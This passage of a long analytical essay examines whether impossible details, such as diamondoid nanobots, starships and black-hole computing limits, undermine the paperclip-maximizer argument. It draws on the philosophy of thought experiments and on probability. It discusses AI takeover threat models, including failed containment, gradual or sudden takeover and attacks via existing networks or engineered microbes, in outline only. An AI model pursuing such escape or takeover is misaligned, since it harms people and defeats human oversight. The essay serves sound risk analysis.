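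Several readers replied that the pace of human research is a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence could work. titotal answered that the essay covered one proposed weapon and wasn't meant to refute AI risk as a whole. Others pointed out that a machine could wait months for a simulation, or skip diamond and kill people with engineered bacteria. But one reader objected that a machine might need nanotechnology to get enough computing power to invent it. Yudkowsky's scenario starts with proteins ordered from commercial laboratories, and those proteins would build the tools for each later stage. titotal couldn't see how tools made of floppy protein would solve the chemical problems of building in diamond.

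### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

titotal described the field as fairly dead, though two or three companies were already working on it. Freitas and Merkle have since co-authored a series of papers from one company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The method comes from Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the inverted version, tall molecules standing on a silicon surface act as the tips, and the flat end of a silicon chip above them is the building site. The molecules can also serve as tools that carry atoms to the site.

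In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. Each tool holds its pair on a germanium atom, under a protective cap of iodine. They first strip hydrogen from two neighbouring silicon atoms to make them reactive. Then they remove the iodine, line up the tool and bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull back, the bond to the germanium usually breaks, leaving the pair on the silicon.

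A single pair of atoms landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The success rate for more complicated targets, including adding a second pair to one already in place, ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then made a version with slightly shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 K (−196 °C). They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten atoms, and in another trial they corrected a mistake by picking up a stray atom.

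These results weaken Smalley's objections. One tool can make and break chosen bonds without the help of many fingers. Stickiness is a problem, but chemists can reduce it by changing the tool or preparing the surface. The results also make titotal's verdict on the field out of date. But they come from preprints by a company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues have not made their data public.

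These experiments are still very far from producing a replicator. All the carbon placements were on silicon rather than diamond, in a vacuum at 4 K, under a laboratory microscope that can't copy itself. With a 93 per cent success rate, the chance of 100 correct placements in a row is less than one in a thousand, and Freitas's simplest replicator has 70 million atoms. Building one would require either far lower error rates or a way to find and repair mistakes automatically, as well as a tool that worked much faster and outside a cryostat.

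### Cells and factories

Bacteria already self-replicate, and the fastest double every 15 to 20 minutes. If a single bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days. This never happens because bacteria run out of food they can digest and need the right temperature and acidity. The artificial replicators in the grey goo story would differ from bacteria because they could eat almost anything and living things could not easily fight back. A superintelligence that wanted only to kill people might manage with a modified microbe, which would not have to outgrow the biosphere or contain any diamond.

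Industry as a whole does something like reproducing itself, though individual factories don't, since mines, mills and power stations supply the parts to build more of them. For now, people do much of the work and decide where the output goes. If machines took over both, each individual technology could be one we already have, and the thirteen doublings between current human energy use and dangerous waste heat would not require control over single atoms. The automation would be new, and so would the power to keep people from stopping it.

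### Is there a largest possible number of paperclips?

A half-joking forum essay argues that physics makes paperclip maximizing impossible at any size. The smallest paperclip would be a wire one atom thick, and losing a single atom would break it, so cosmic rays and ordinary wear would quickly destroy tiny paperclips. A planet-sized paperclip would be crushed by its own gravity, and its core would melt. Island-sized ones might hold their shape, but they would attract each other and collide unless the machine spaced them light years apart. Normal-sized paperclips would suffer from both problems, and eventually they would break faster than the machine could make them. The essay concludes that we can dismiss Bostrom's thought experiment.

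Readers replied that maximizing means going up to the limit, wherever it is. Suppose that the machine makes *r* paperclips a year and that a fraction *λ* of the existing ones break each year. Their number approaches

*N* = *r*/*λ*

and then stays there. Breakage sets a ceiling, but the machine can raise the ceiling by making more paperclips or by making them last longer. In Yudkowsky's definition, a paperclip counts for as long as it exists, so with a fixed amount of metal and no recycling the best size is the one with the highest ratio of average lifetime to mass. Finding that size may be difficult, but the difficulty would not make the machine give up.

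Gravity doesn't rule out large numbers of paperclips either. The Earth's iron would make about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, and they would not have to lie in one heap. The asteroid belt contains millions of separate objects that have not merged into a planet in more than four billion years. The essay also notes that making and replacing paperclips would take ever more energy. That supports the premise the essay disputes, because a machine that must keep replacing paperclips needs more resources.

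The essay asks what counts as a paperclip, which is a real question. Readers agreed that it matters how an AI applies a concept such as "paperclip" or "happiness" to cases its designers never considered. But an AI with a strange definition would still act on it, and people would lose their resources whether it made paperclips or things that only resembled them.

### Computers and black holes

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts argues that discussions of extreme AI risk consider what is logically possible but neglect what is physically possible. In particular, computing power cannot be unlimited, because enough computers in one place would collapse into a black hole.

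His example is a server that holds eight GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and has a mass *m* of 130 kilograms and a volume *V* of 0.15 cubic metres. A ball of *N* servers becomes a black hole when its radius is no larger than 2*GNm*/*c*². The mass grows in proportion to *N* but the radius only as its cube root, so a large enough ball always qualifies. Setting the two radii equal gives

*N* = [(3*V*/4π)^(1/3) · *c*²/(2*Gm*)]^(3/2) ≈ 2.2 × 10³⁶.

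Roberts rounds the limit to 10³⁷ and refers to servers in one place and GPUs in another. My figure is 2.2 × 10³⁶ servers, which would contain about 1.8 × 10³⁷ GPUs.

At 130 kilograms each, the servers would have a total mass of 2.9 × 10³⁸ kilograms, which is about 50 trillion Earths or 150 million Suns. With 10³⁷ servers, the mass would be more than 200 trillion Earths. A machine that turned all of Earth into servers would make about 5 × 10²² of them, or about one 50-trillionth of the limit.

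Real servers would not keep their shape in such a pile. A cold object heavier than about three Suns can't support itself against its own gravity, so a compact heap could collapse at around a million Earth masses. That is far more than the mass of all the planets in the solar system. The machine could also avoid collapse by spreading its computers out, though communication between them would be slower.

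Waste heat would limit computing on the Earth long before gravity did. Roberts says one server uses about 10 kilowatts. About 12 trillion such servers would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, but would have less than a billionth of the Earth's mass. He also discusses more immediate obstacles, such as the cost of chips, the supply of electricity and the shrinking room to make transistors smaller. Unlike the black-hole limit, these could delay a dangerous machine.

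Sequoia Capital, an investment firm where Roberts was an AI Fellow, published the essay, which ends by encouraging researchers and founders to be optimistic. Its conclusion is still modest. Roberts thinks physical limits on computing matter to someone who imagines an infinitely powerful god, but probably don't matter in practice to someone who regards AI as a new technology, even an incredibly transformative one. The paperclip argument needs a machine that can overcome human resistance, which takes far less than infinite power. One of the godlike abilities Roberts lists is closer to what the argument needs: an AI that uses the internet to create artificial life. He writes "I really don't know" about whether physics would prevent it.

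## When does an impossible assumption spoil a thought experiment?

An impossible assumption spoils a thought experiment when the conclusion depends on it. But it is often hard to tell which details a conclusion depends on, and philosophers disagree about how far an imagined case can depart from reality and still teach us anything.

Whether an impossible assumption spoils a thought experiment also depends heavily on the experiment's purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), few people object to thought experiments that illustrate or teach, and the controversy is over using them to investigate reality. Bostrom offered the paperclip story as an illustration, but the numbered argument behind it ends with a claim about what a real machine would do, so that argument has to meet the stricter standard for investigating reality.

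### Thought experiments as arguments

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in the form of a story. On his definition, it involves a hypothetical or counterfactual state of affairs and details that are irrelevant to the generality of the conclusion. Replacing the story with its premises would therefore not weaken the case for the conclusion, though it might make the argument harder to follow.

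Einstein's accelerated box shows how a fanciful detail can be harmless. He imagined a physicist in a closed box, far from any star or planet, while someone outside pulls the box with a constant acceleration *a*. If the physicist lets go of a ball, nothing pulls on it any more and the floor catches up with it. The floor gains ½*at*² on the ball in a time *t*. On Earth, a ball falls ½*gt*² in the same time, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Neither distance depends on the ball's weight, so if *a* equals *g*, the physicist can't tell by dropping things whether the box is accelerating through space or standing on the ground. This reasoning led Einstein to one of the basic principles of general relativity.

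The argument depends on the fact that all objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum, which people know from experience. It doesn't matter who pulls the box, since a rocket would do as well, and a camera could replace the physicist.

The box is also idealized. Real gravity pulls towards the centre of the Earth, so two balls dropped two metres apart move slightly closer together as they fall, which wouldn't happen in space. Over a fall of two metres, the gap narrows by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The idealization is harmless because we can calculate the error and make it as small as we like by choosing a smaller box.

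In another of Norton's examples, the impossible detail ruins the result. A helicopter rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v* produces a lift of *mv*. Suppose that we make the rotor *k* times as wide and turn it at 1/*k* of the speed. On Norton's assumptions, it moves *k* times as much air each second at 1/*k* of the speed, so the lift is

(*km*)(*v*/*k*) = *mv*,

the same as before. If we continue for ever, we arrive at an infinitely large rotor that produces lift without turning. But we could also start with a rotor at rest, which produces no lift, and enlarge it for ever. The infinite rotor then produces none.

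The calculation is sound for rotors of finite size. Making a rotor *k* times as wide cuts the power needed to hover to 1/*k* of what it was, which is why the few pedal-powered helicopters that have flown had enormous, slow rotors. A critic who rejected the calculation because infinite rotors can't exist would lose a correct result about large ones. Likewise, the impossibility of a machine that consumes all the matter in existence is a poor reason to reject a claim about a machine that consumes farmland.

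The exotic detail in a thought experiment isn't always the one at fault. Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, describes a rod cut from a metal plate, which leaves a slot of exactly the same length. The rod then flies towards the slot at great speed. According to special relativity, moving objects contract along their direction of motion, so for an observer on the plate, the rod is shorter than the slot and passes through. But for an observer on the rod, the slot is moving and seems too short for the rod to pass, so relativity appears to contradict itself.

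The mistake is the innocent-looking assumption that the rod and the slot are parallel for both observers. If they are parallel for the observer on the plate, they are tilted relative to each other for the observer on the rod, and the tilt lets the rod through. No laboratory could do this with a metal rod, but that impossibility isn't the source of the error. Someone who checked only the exotic details would miss the false assumption. Likewise, a critic of the paperclip argument who concentrates on starships could overlook a weaker assumption about how machines pursue goals.

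Some philosophers reject Norton's account. James Brown, for example, holds that a few thought experiments give us direct insight into the laws of nature. Defenders of the paperclip argument claim no such insight, so they can accept Norton's standard that a conclusion is only as well supported as the premises that remain when the story's details are removed.

### How far from the actual world?

Kathleen Wilkes, an Oxford philosopher, thought her colleagues invented impossible cases far too freely. In *Real People* (1988), she compares thought experiments with laboratory experiments. A good experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest steady. Someone who imagines a case has to do the same, so they need to know which background conditions stay as they are in our world.

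One of Wilkes's examples is the ring of Gyges, from Plato's *Republic*, which makes its wearer invisible. If everyone had such a ring, would anyone still behave morally? To answer, we would need to know whether invisible people could still be caught, and how a society that had always had such rings would bring up its children and deal with theft. We have no experience of such a society, so our answer is a guess. Häggqvist (1992), reviewing her book, notes that Wilkes bases her own discussion of personal identity on an impressive range of cases from medicine, psychiatry and philosophy.

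Faster-than-light travel illustrates her worry. We can't add faster-than-light ships to our world and leave everything else unchanged, because they could carry messages into the past. A story with such ships is about a different world, and we don't know what else would happen there.

Wilkes's worry also applies to an assumption that defenders can't drop, which is that one superintelligence appears in a world otherwise like today's. People who could build a superintelligence would probably have built many slightly weaker machines first. They might use those machines to defend themselves, or might already have handed their factories and power stations over to them. Either change would affect how easily the superintelligence could overcome human resistance. Her objection makes confident predictions harder to justify, though it doesn't show that the superintelligence would fail.

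In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) relied on the sort of case that Wilkes distrusted. In his best-known story, a scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. Parfit asks whether the person who wakes up on Mars is him. He quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's doubt that our words have any settled meaning in such unprecedented circumstances. Parfit replies that these stories arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves rather than about words.

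Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, distinguishes deeply impossible cases, which break the laws of nature, from merely technically impossible ones, which are only beyond what anyone can build. He calls the exact copying of a brain merely technically impossible and another philosopher's example, iron that floats, deeply impossible. In the paperclip story, a faster-than-light starship would be deeply impossible. Von Neumann probes and superintelligence itself are technically impossible for now, as far as anyone knows.

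Parfit doesn't rule out deeply impossible cases. Einstein asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light at the same speed. He would have seen a light wave standing still, but neither experience nor the accepted equations for light allowed such a wave. The impossibility did no harm because the case exposed a conflict in physics. But Parfit warns that impossibility can make a case irrelevant, depending on the question.

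The warning matters here because he was asking a different question, about what people believe about their own survival. Imagining a teletransporter can reveal those beliefs even if nobody ever builds one. The paperclip argument concerns what a machine would actually do. A deeply impossible device adds no support to its conclusion, since no machine will ever have one. The support from a technically impossible device depends on how likely it is that someone, or some machine, will build it.

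### Changing one detail at a time

Some impossible details don't matter. *What does philosophy contribute to the study of the mind?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red. No human could know that much, but the story is about whether she learns something when she finally sees red, so human limits on knowledge don't matter here.

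The philosopher Daniel Dennett was less tolerant of the story, objecting that readers don't imagine its premise. They picture someone who knows a great deal about colour, which is very different from knowing everything about it. Readers can make a similar mistake with the paperclip story. We can't picture a mind that far outperforms our own, so we tend to picture a clever engineer, whom people could surely stop, or an unstoppable god.

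Dennett called stories of this kind "intuition pumps" and used many himself. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a forum essay, explains how he tested them. Following a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he treated each story as a device with many knobs. We should turn every knob and see whether our reaction changes. According to the essay, a good story should not be too sensitive to changes that look irrelevant.

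His favourite target was the Chinese Room. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Hofstadter and Dennett varied the size of the system, its material, the accuracy of the computation, who was in the room and how fast he worked. They found that different versions drew attention to different problems and suggested different conclusions. Hofstadter pointed out that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" led readers to underestimate the size and complexity of the program by many orders of magnitude. We shouldn't trust the conviction that nothing in the room understands Chinese if it depends on picturing a few notes on a desk.

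Dennett added the rule of thumb that a thought experiment's usefulness is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality". The rule explains his impatience with smiling demons that freeze water. But it can't replace the test, because Einstein's imagined ride beside a light beam departs very far from reality and was still very useful.

Scientists who work with mathematical models have a related method. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins observed that every model of a living population contains false simplifications. He suggested building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), the philosopher Michael Weisberg turned this into a procedure. We find the result the models share and the common structure that produces it, then claim that,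 other things being equal, the result will follow wherever that structure exists.

A standard example concerns pests and the predators that eat them. Let *V* be the number of pests and *P* the number of predators, with

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP* and d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*.

Here *r* is the pests' growth rate, *m* is the predators' death rate, and *a* and *b* describe how often predators catch pests and how well they turn them into offspring. Over time, the pests average *m*/(*ab*) and the predators *r*/*a*. Now suppose that a farmer sprays a poison that kills both at a rate *δ*, smaller than *r*. The averages become

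*V* = (*m* + *δ*)/(*ab*) and *P* = (*r* − *δ*)/*a*.

Spraying leaves the farmer with more pests than before. The result still holds if we limit the pests' food supply, so it doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption that they could multiply forever.

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that models can agree because they share a false assumption. Both models here assume that the predators' numbers depend on this particular pest. If the predators mainly eat something else, more models with the same assumption will agree and still be wrong.

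### Which details of the paperclip story matter?

We can now change one detail of the paperclip story at a time, keep the rest, and check whether each of three conclusions still follows. Conclusion A is that people lose control of the resources they live on, B is that the machine physically converts the Earth, and C is that it converts much of the reachable universe.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
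| Staples instead of paperclips | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| A hundred goals, none of them about people | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Travel at no more than half the speed of light | Follows | Follows | Follows, with fewer stars |
| No travel beyond the solar system | Follows | Follows | Fails |
| No industry beyond the Earth's surface | Follows | Fails | Fails |
| A small goal, and a machine that stops when it has probably met it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
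| Roughly human ability | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Strong concern for people | Fails | Fails | May follow, without the Earth |

"Fails" means only that the conclusion no longer follows from the story. It might still come true for some other reason.

The choice of product hardly matters to the argument, because staples and computers need metal and energy just as paperclips do. The exception is a product that requires living, healthy people, such as a good school, because the machine would then have a reason to keep them alive. Limits on travel and scale matter only for conclusions about large distances or amounts.

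The openness of the goal matters much more, and the test is whether the goal takes more than people can spare, not whether it is finite. A trillion one-gram paperclips would take a million tonnes of steel, less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A goal of 10²⁷ paperclips is also finite, but it would take about half of the iron in the Earth, most of which is in the core. Even a small goal is harmless only if the machine stops once it has met it. The machine that Bostrom described to Miles has a small goal but seeks unlimited certainty that it has met it, so it could go on counting its paperclips after it had made enough.

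Reducing the machine's advantage removes all three conclusions too. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki page on the paperclip maximizer, a machine with roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin to manufacture them. Such a machine would not be a threat to people. A more capable machine could reach a point where people could no longer protect the resources they need to live, well before it could dismantle Mercury. Nobody knows where that point is, and much of the real disagreement about A is about how far above human ability it lies. B and C require far more engineering than A does.

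The last necessary assumption is that the machine is indifferent to people. Yudkowsky wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it can use your atoms for something else. The atoms themselves are a weak reason to worry. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for four paperclips, and all the people on Earth together contain roughly as much as the steel industry produces in ten minutes. People are in far more danger because they depend on land, water and sunlight that the machine could also use, and because they might try to switch it off. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the machine having a use for people's atoms.

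If the machine cared strongly about people, C would no longer entail A and B. A machine that valued both people and paperclips could leave the Earth alone and convert other galaxies. People would still be alive, though many would regret the loss of the galaxies.

Orzack and Sober's objection applies to these results. Stories about staples, clocks and molecular squiggles lead to the same conclusions as the one about paperclips, but they all involve the same machine, which pursues a fixed score as far as it can and is able to defeat resistance. If no real AI would behave like that, all the stories fail, and adding another product can't reveal the mistake. Bostrom's case of competing digital minds gives A some independent support, but it still assumes machines that outcompete people, and it doesn't support B or C.

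### Fair simplifications and evasive ones

Critics often object that no real machine would care about only one thing. Yudkowsky replied on social media that they have mistaken a simplification for the point of the story. He compared himself to someone who explains how burning aircraft fuel could destroy a skyscraper, leaves relativity out of the calculation, and then spends ten years listening to conspiracy theorists say he denies relativity. In his view, a machine that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce the same outcome, and one goal is easier to explain. He thinks it matters only that none of the machine's goals is a universe full of conscious beings who enjoy life and care about each other.

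Relativity can safely be left out of the fuel calculation because anyone can work out how little it matters. Burning a kilogram of aircraft fuel releases about 43 megajoules, and dividing by *c*² shows that this energy carries away about half a billionth of a kilogram of mass. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the number of goals without knowing what the goals are, and in some cases the error would be enormous.

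Suppose that the machine has a weak preference, worth *w*, for letting people keep their sunlight, and that its other goals have diminishing returns, so that its total score is

ln *R* + *w*,

where *R* is the energy it has for everything else. It gets *w* only if it spares people's sunlight. Giving up a small fraction *f* of the Sun's output lowers ln *R* by about *f*. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion, so the machine would leave us our sunlight if *w* were greater than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a score that simply counts paperclips, sparing us would cost one two-billionth of all the paperclips it could ever make, and a weak preference might not be worth that many. The calculation leaves out the risk that people would interfere, which gives the machine another reason to remove them. Even so, a second goal can change the outcome completely if it concerns people.

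Yudkowsky's own example has a hundred goals whose value levels off, so his reply depends on none of them being about people's welfare. He considers the chance of such a goal practically zero. He says a hundred monkeys at typewriters are, for all practical purposes, no more likely to produce Shakespeare than one. He accepts that training on human writing could make human values much more likely, but he thinks they would remain very unlikely, just as monkeys that typed common sequences of English letters would still not write a play. Whether training an AI resembles this is a question about machine learning, and the comparison with relativity assumes an answer to it.

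The comparison also defends leaving something out, whereas the physics objection is about something added. If an author has left out a real complication, such as extra goals or rival machines, we have to put it back and see whether the conclusion survives. Furman argues in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?* that thought experiments work because they remove distracting details, but may accidentally remove relevant information too. If the author has added an impossible device, we have to take it away, and Yudkowsky's reply gives no reason to think that the conclusion would survive without it.

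Scott Alexander, a blogger, discussed a similar problem in *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009). A doctor has ten patients who will die without new organs, and a lone traveller arrives whose organs would save them all. Should the doctor kill him? Someone who answers that the transplants would fail for biological reasons has avoided the moral question. Alexander therefore asks what the doctor should do in the least convenient possible world, where everyone is compatible with everyone else.

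This is a good way to answer a critic who says that we are safe because nothing can travel faster than light. In the least convenient world for that critic, the machine never leaves the Earth and uses only mines, mills and power stations, but it still has a use for everything people own and can still take it. The critic then has to explain why people would be safe. Defenders should accept the same test. Their least convenient world has many rival AIs, goals that a machine can satisfy with few resources, and no molecular nanotechnology. If the conclusion doesn't hold in that world, they need to explain why ours is different.

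Alexander's method suits moral questions better than predictions. The doctor's case tests a principle, so we can stipulate that the organs match and learn something from the answer. But if a defender says "suppose that the machine could overcome all resistance", they are assuming premise 3, which is the premise the critic disputes. We can grant it in order to examine the other premises, but we can't apply the conclusion to the actual world without showing that the supposition is true here.

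A defender can also be evasive by changing the conclusion. Someone might describe galaxies of paperclips to make the danger vivid and, when a critic questions the starships, reply that only the loss of farmland matters. Defending A alone is reasonable, but the defender can then claim only the danger in A. Arguments that depend on the size of C, such as those that count the lives distant stars could support, also depend on the starships.

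The evasion is harder to spot when the questionable detail supports a premise. Suppose a reader doubts that a machine could defeat all of humanity, and a defender persuades her by describing diamondoid bacteria that kill everyone before anyone notices. She then reads titotal's account of the chemistry and decides that such devices may be impossible. If the defender replies that the bacteria were only an illustration, she is entitled to ask what else supports the premise. The defender might suggest an engineered virus, as some of titotal's readers suggested engineered bacteria, and she can then judge how likely that is to work. Without an alternative, she has no more reason to accept the premise than she did at the start.

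## How much should a false detail lower the probability of the conclusion?

A false detail should lower the probability of the conclusion only as far as the conclusion depended on it. A short formula gives the size of the reduction, which can range from zero to the entire probability. Without the formula, people easily misjudge the reduction, because extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely.

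### Why details persuade

Suppose a story says that a machine builds diamondoid bacteria and kills everyone with them. If the story comes true, a machine has killed everyone, but a machine could also kill everyone in some other way. The detailed story therefore can't be more probable than its outline. For any two events X and Y,

P(X and Y) ≤ P(Y).

Under the conjunction rule, two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed how readily people break this rule. In one experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.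 Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. But when another 119 students rated each statement on a scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, 82 per cent still rated the longer one higher.

Expert knowledge didn't prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, such as one about a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91 per cent ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

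Their forecasting experiment is closest to the paperclip story. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the probability at 2.2 per cent for such a flood anywhere in North America, and at 3.1 per cent for one caused by an earthquake in California.

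Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, concluded from these results that we should treat every added detail as a burden and ask how anybody could know it. His example is a futurist who predicts a nanotechnological war that begins when China breaks an arms agreement. Evidence that such a war is possible does not support the claim that China would break the agreement. The rule applies equally to his own scenario involving diamondoid bacteria. Laboratories sell proteins to order, but this is very little evidence for the later stages of that scenario.

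Readers of the essay said that details can also be useful. One said that detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen" and help people who struggle with abstract claims. Another suggested that the invasion of Poland might have shown some forecasters a cause they hadn't considered for a diplomatic break. That would have been a good reason to raise their estimate of a break, though they would still have to rate a break from any cause at least as likely as one caused by an invasion.

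### What changes when a detail is ruled out

Let C be any conclusion, whether about farmland or galaxies, and let D be a detail of the story that leads to it. Since D is either true or false,

P(C) = P(D)P(C|D) + P(not D)P(C|not D),

where P(C|D) means the probability of C if D is true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential risk from AI in the same way, into outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe and outcomes that don't. It adds that nobody may leave out the second term without explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Critics who treat the failure of one story as the failure of its conclusion make that assumption without stating it.

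If someone shows that D is false, the probability of C becomes P(C|not D). It has fallen by

P(D) × [P(C|D) − P(C|not D)].

Learning that detail D is false greatly lowers the probability of conclusion C only if D was fairly probable beforehand and C was much more probable with D than without it. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of any real risk.

| Detail | Probability of D | Probability of C if D is true | Probability of C if D is false | C before ruling out D | C afterwards |
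|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Major | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Indispensable | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The starting probability is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32 in the minor case and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 in the major case. Two people can therefore begin with almost the same confidence in C, hear the same refutation and rightly end up at 0.3 and 0.1. Diamondoid bacteria are a major detail for a reader who believed mainly because of them that a machine could defeat humanity, but a minor one for a reader who thinks an engineered virus would work about as well.

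The last row is the limiting case, in which C can't happen without D. The test for necessary assumptions identifies the details an argument depends on, but if one of those details is false, the conclusion may still come true in some other way. Its probability falls to zero only if it can't come true any other way.

Ruling out faster-than-light travel hardly changes the probability that people lose the resources they live on. If someone already considered such travel impossible, ruling it out changes no probability at all, because their P(D) was already zero.

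Most objections make a detail less probable without ruling it out. If titotal's account of the chemistry persuaded someone to halve P(D) in the major case, from 0.6 to 0.3, P(C) would fall from 0.34 to 0.22. Häggström (2021) similarly argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an objection based on moral realism might be right, so it lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. He also warns that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", and estimates the probability over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

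Ruling out a detail can even raise the probability of the conclusion. Billy Brown thought that a machine with "reality engineering" would hardly care about its supply of atoms. If he was right, people would be safer if such engineering were possible, so a proof that it is impossible would raise the probability that a superintelligence would harm them.

### From one story to many routes

Defenders can make the conclusion less dependent on any one detail by describing several routes to it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) does this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top, and each layer below shows what could cause the one above. An AND gate requires all the conditions beneath it to hold, while an OR gate requires only one.

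Their top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Lower down, the tree branches mostly through OR gates. For instance, people might build the first self-improving AI by emulating a whole human brain or by inventing a new design. Attempts at safe goals might fail because of a mistaken theory, a coding error or sabotage. Many of the lists end with a branch marked "other". Where Barrett and Baum couldn't tell whether safety requires every measure on a list or just one, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". They assigned no probabilities because they considered many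 of the quantities too uncertain.

An OR gate limits the damage when one route fails. If *n* routes are independent and have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose, for illustration, that three independent routes to the conclusion each have a 10 per cent probability. The probability that at least one of them holds is about 27 per cent, and ruling one out lowers it to 19 per cent.

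Kaj Sotala went further and questioned whether the machine has to be superintelligent at all. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he concedes that critics are right to complain about burdensome details in the usual takeover story. He replaces it with a set of scenarios that vary in five ways: how great an advantage the AI gains, how capable it has to be before it turns against people, where its capabilities come from, how it gains autonomy, and whether there is one AI or several. In his "classic takeover", a single AI improves itself, escapes and attacks people. In his "gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over decisions to many AIs because it is profitable, until they can no longer manage without them. An AI might also need only one crucial capability, such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people.

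None of Sotala's four example scenarios needs a starship or a nanomachine. But some involve only a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a disaster that kills ten million people or more, whereas the classic takeover involves an advantage great enough for world domination. People could survive the smaller disaster and keep control of their farmland, though Sotala replies that it could cause enough turmoil to make a worse disaster more likely.

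Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, shows how an objection can rule out one route to catastrophe but leave others open. He considers only fast catastrophes, in which each crucial step takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. He thinks a superintelligence could not cause one by inventing new physical technology, because that would require experiments, which take time however intelligent it is. It could still take over dangerous equipment that already exists, or gain power by purely digital means. If he is right, the slowness of experiments is a good objection to a sudden attack with newly invented nanomachines, but a poor one to an attack through existing computer networks.

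### Shared premises and long lists

Critics answer that the routes may be less separate than they look. Suppose that three routes have a probability of 10 per cent each, as before, but all depend on a premise that is only 30 per cent likely to be true. If the premise is true, each route has one chance in three. The probability that at least one succeeds is then

0.3 × [1 − (2/3)³] ≈ 0.21,

rather than 0.27. More importantly, no number of extra routes can raise it above 0.3, while a hundred independent routes at 10 per cent each would make the outcome almost certain. If the shared premise is false, every route fails at once.

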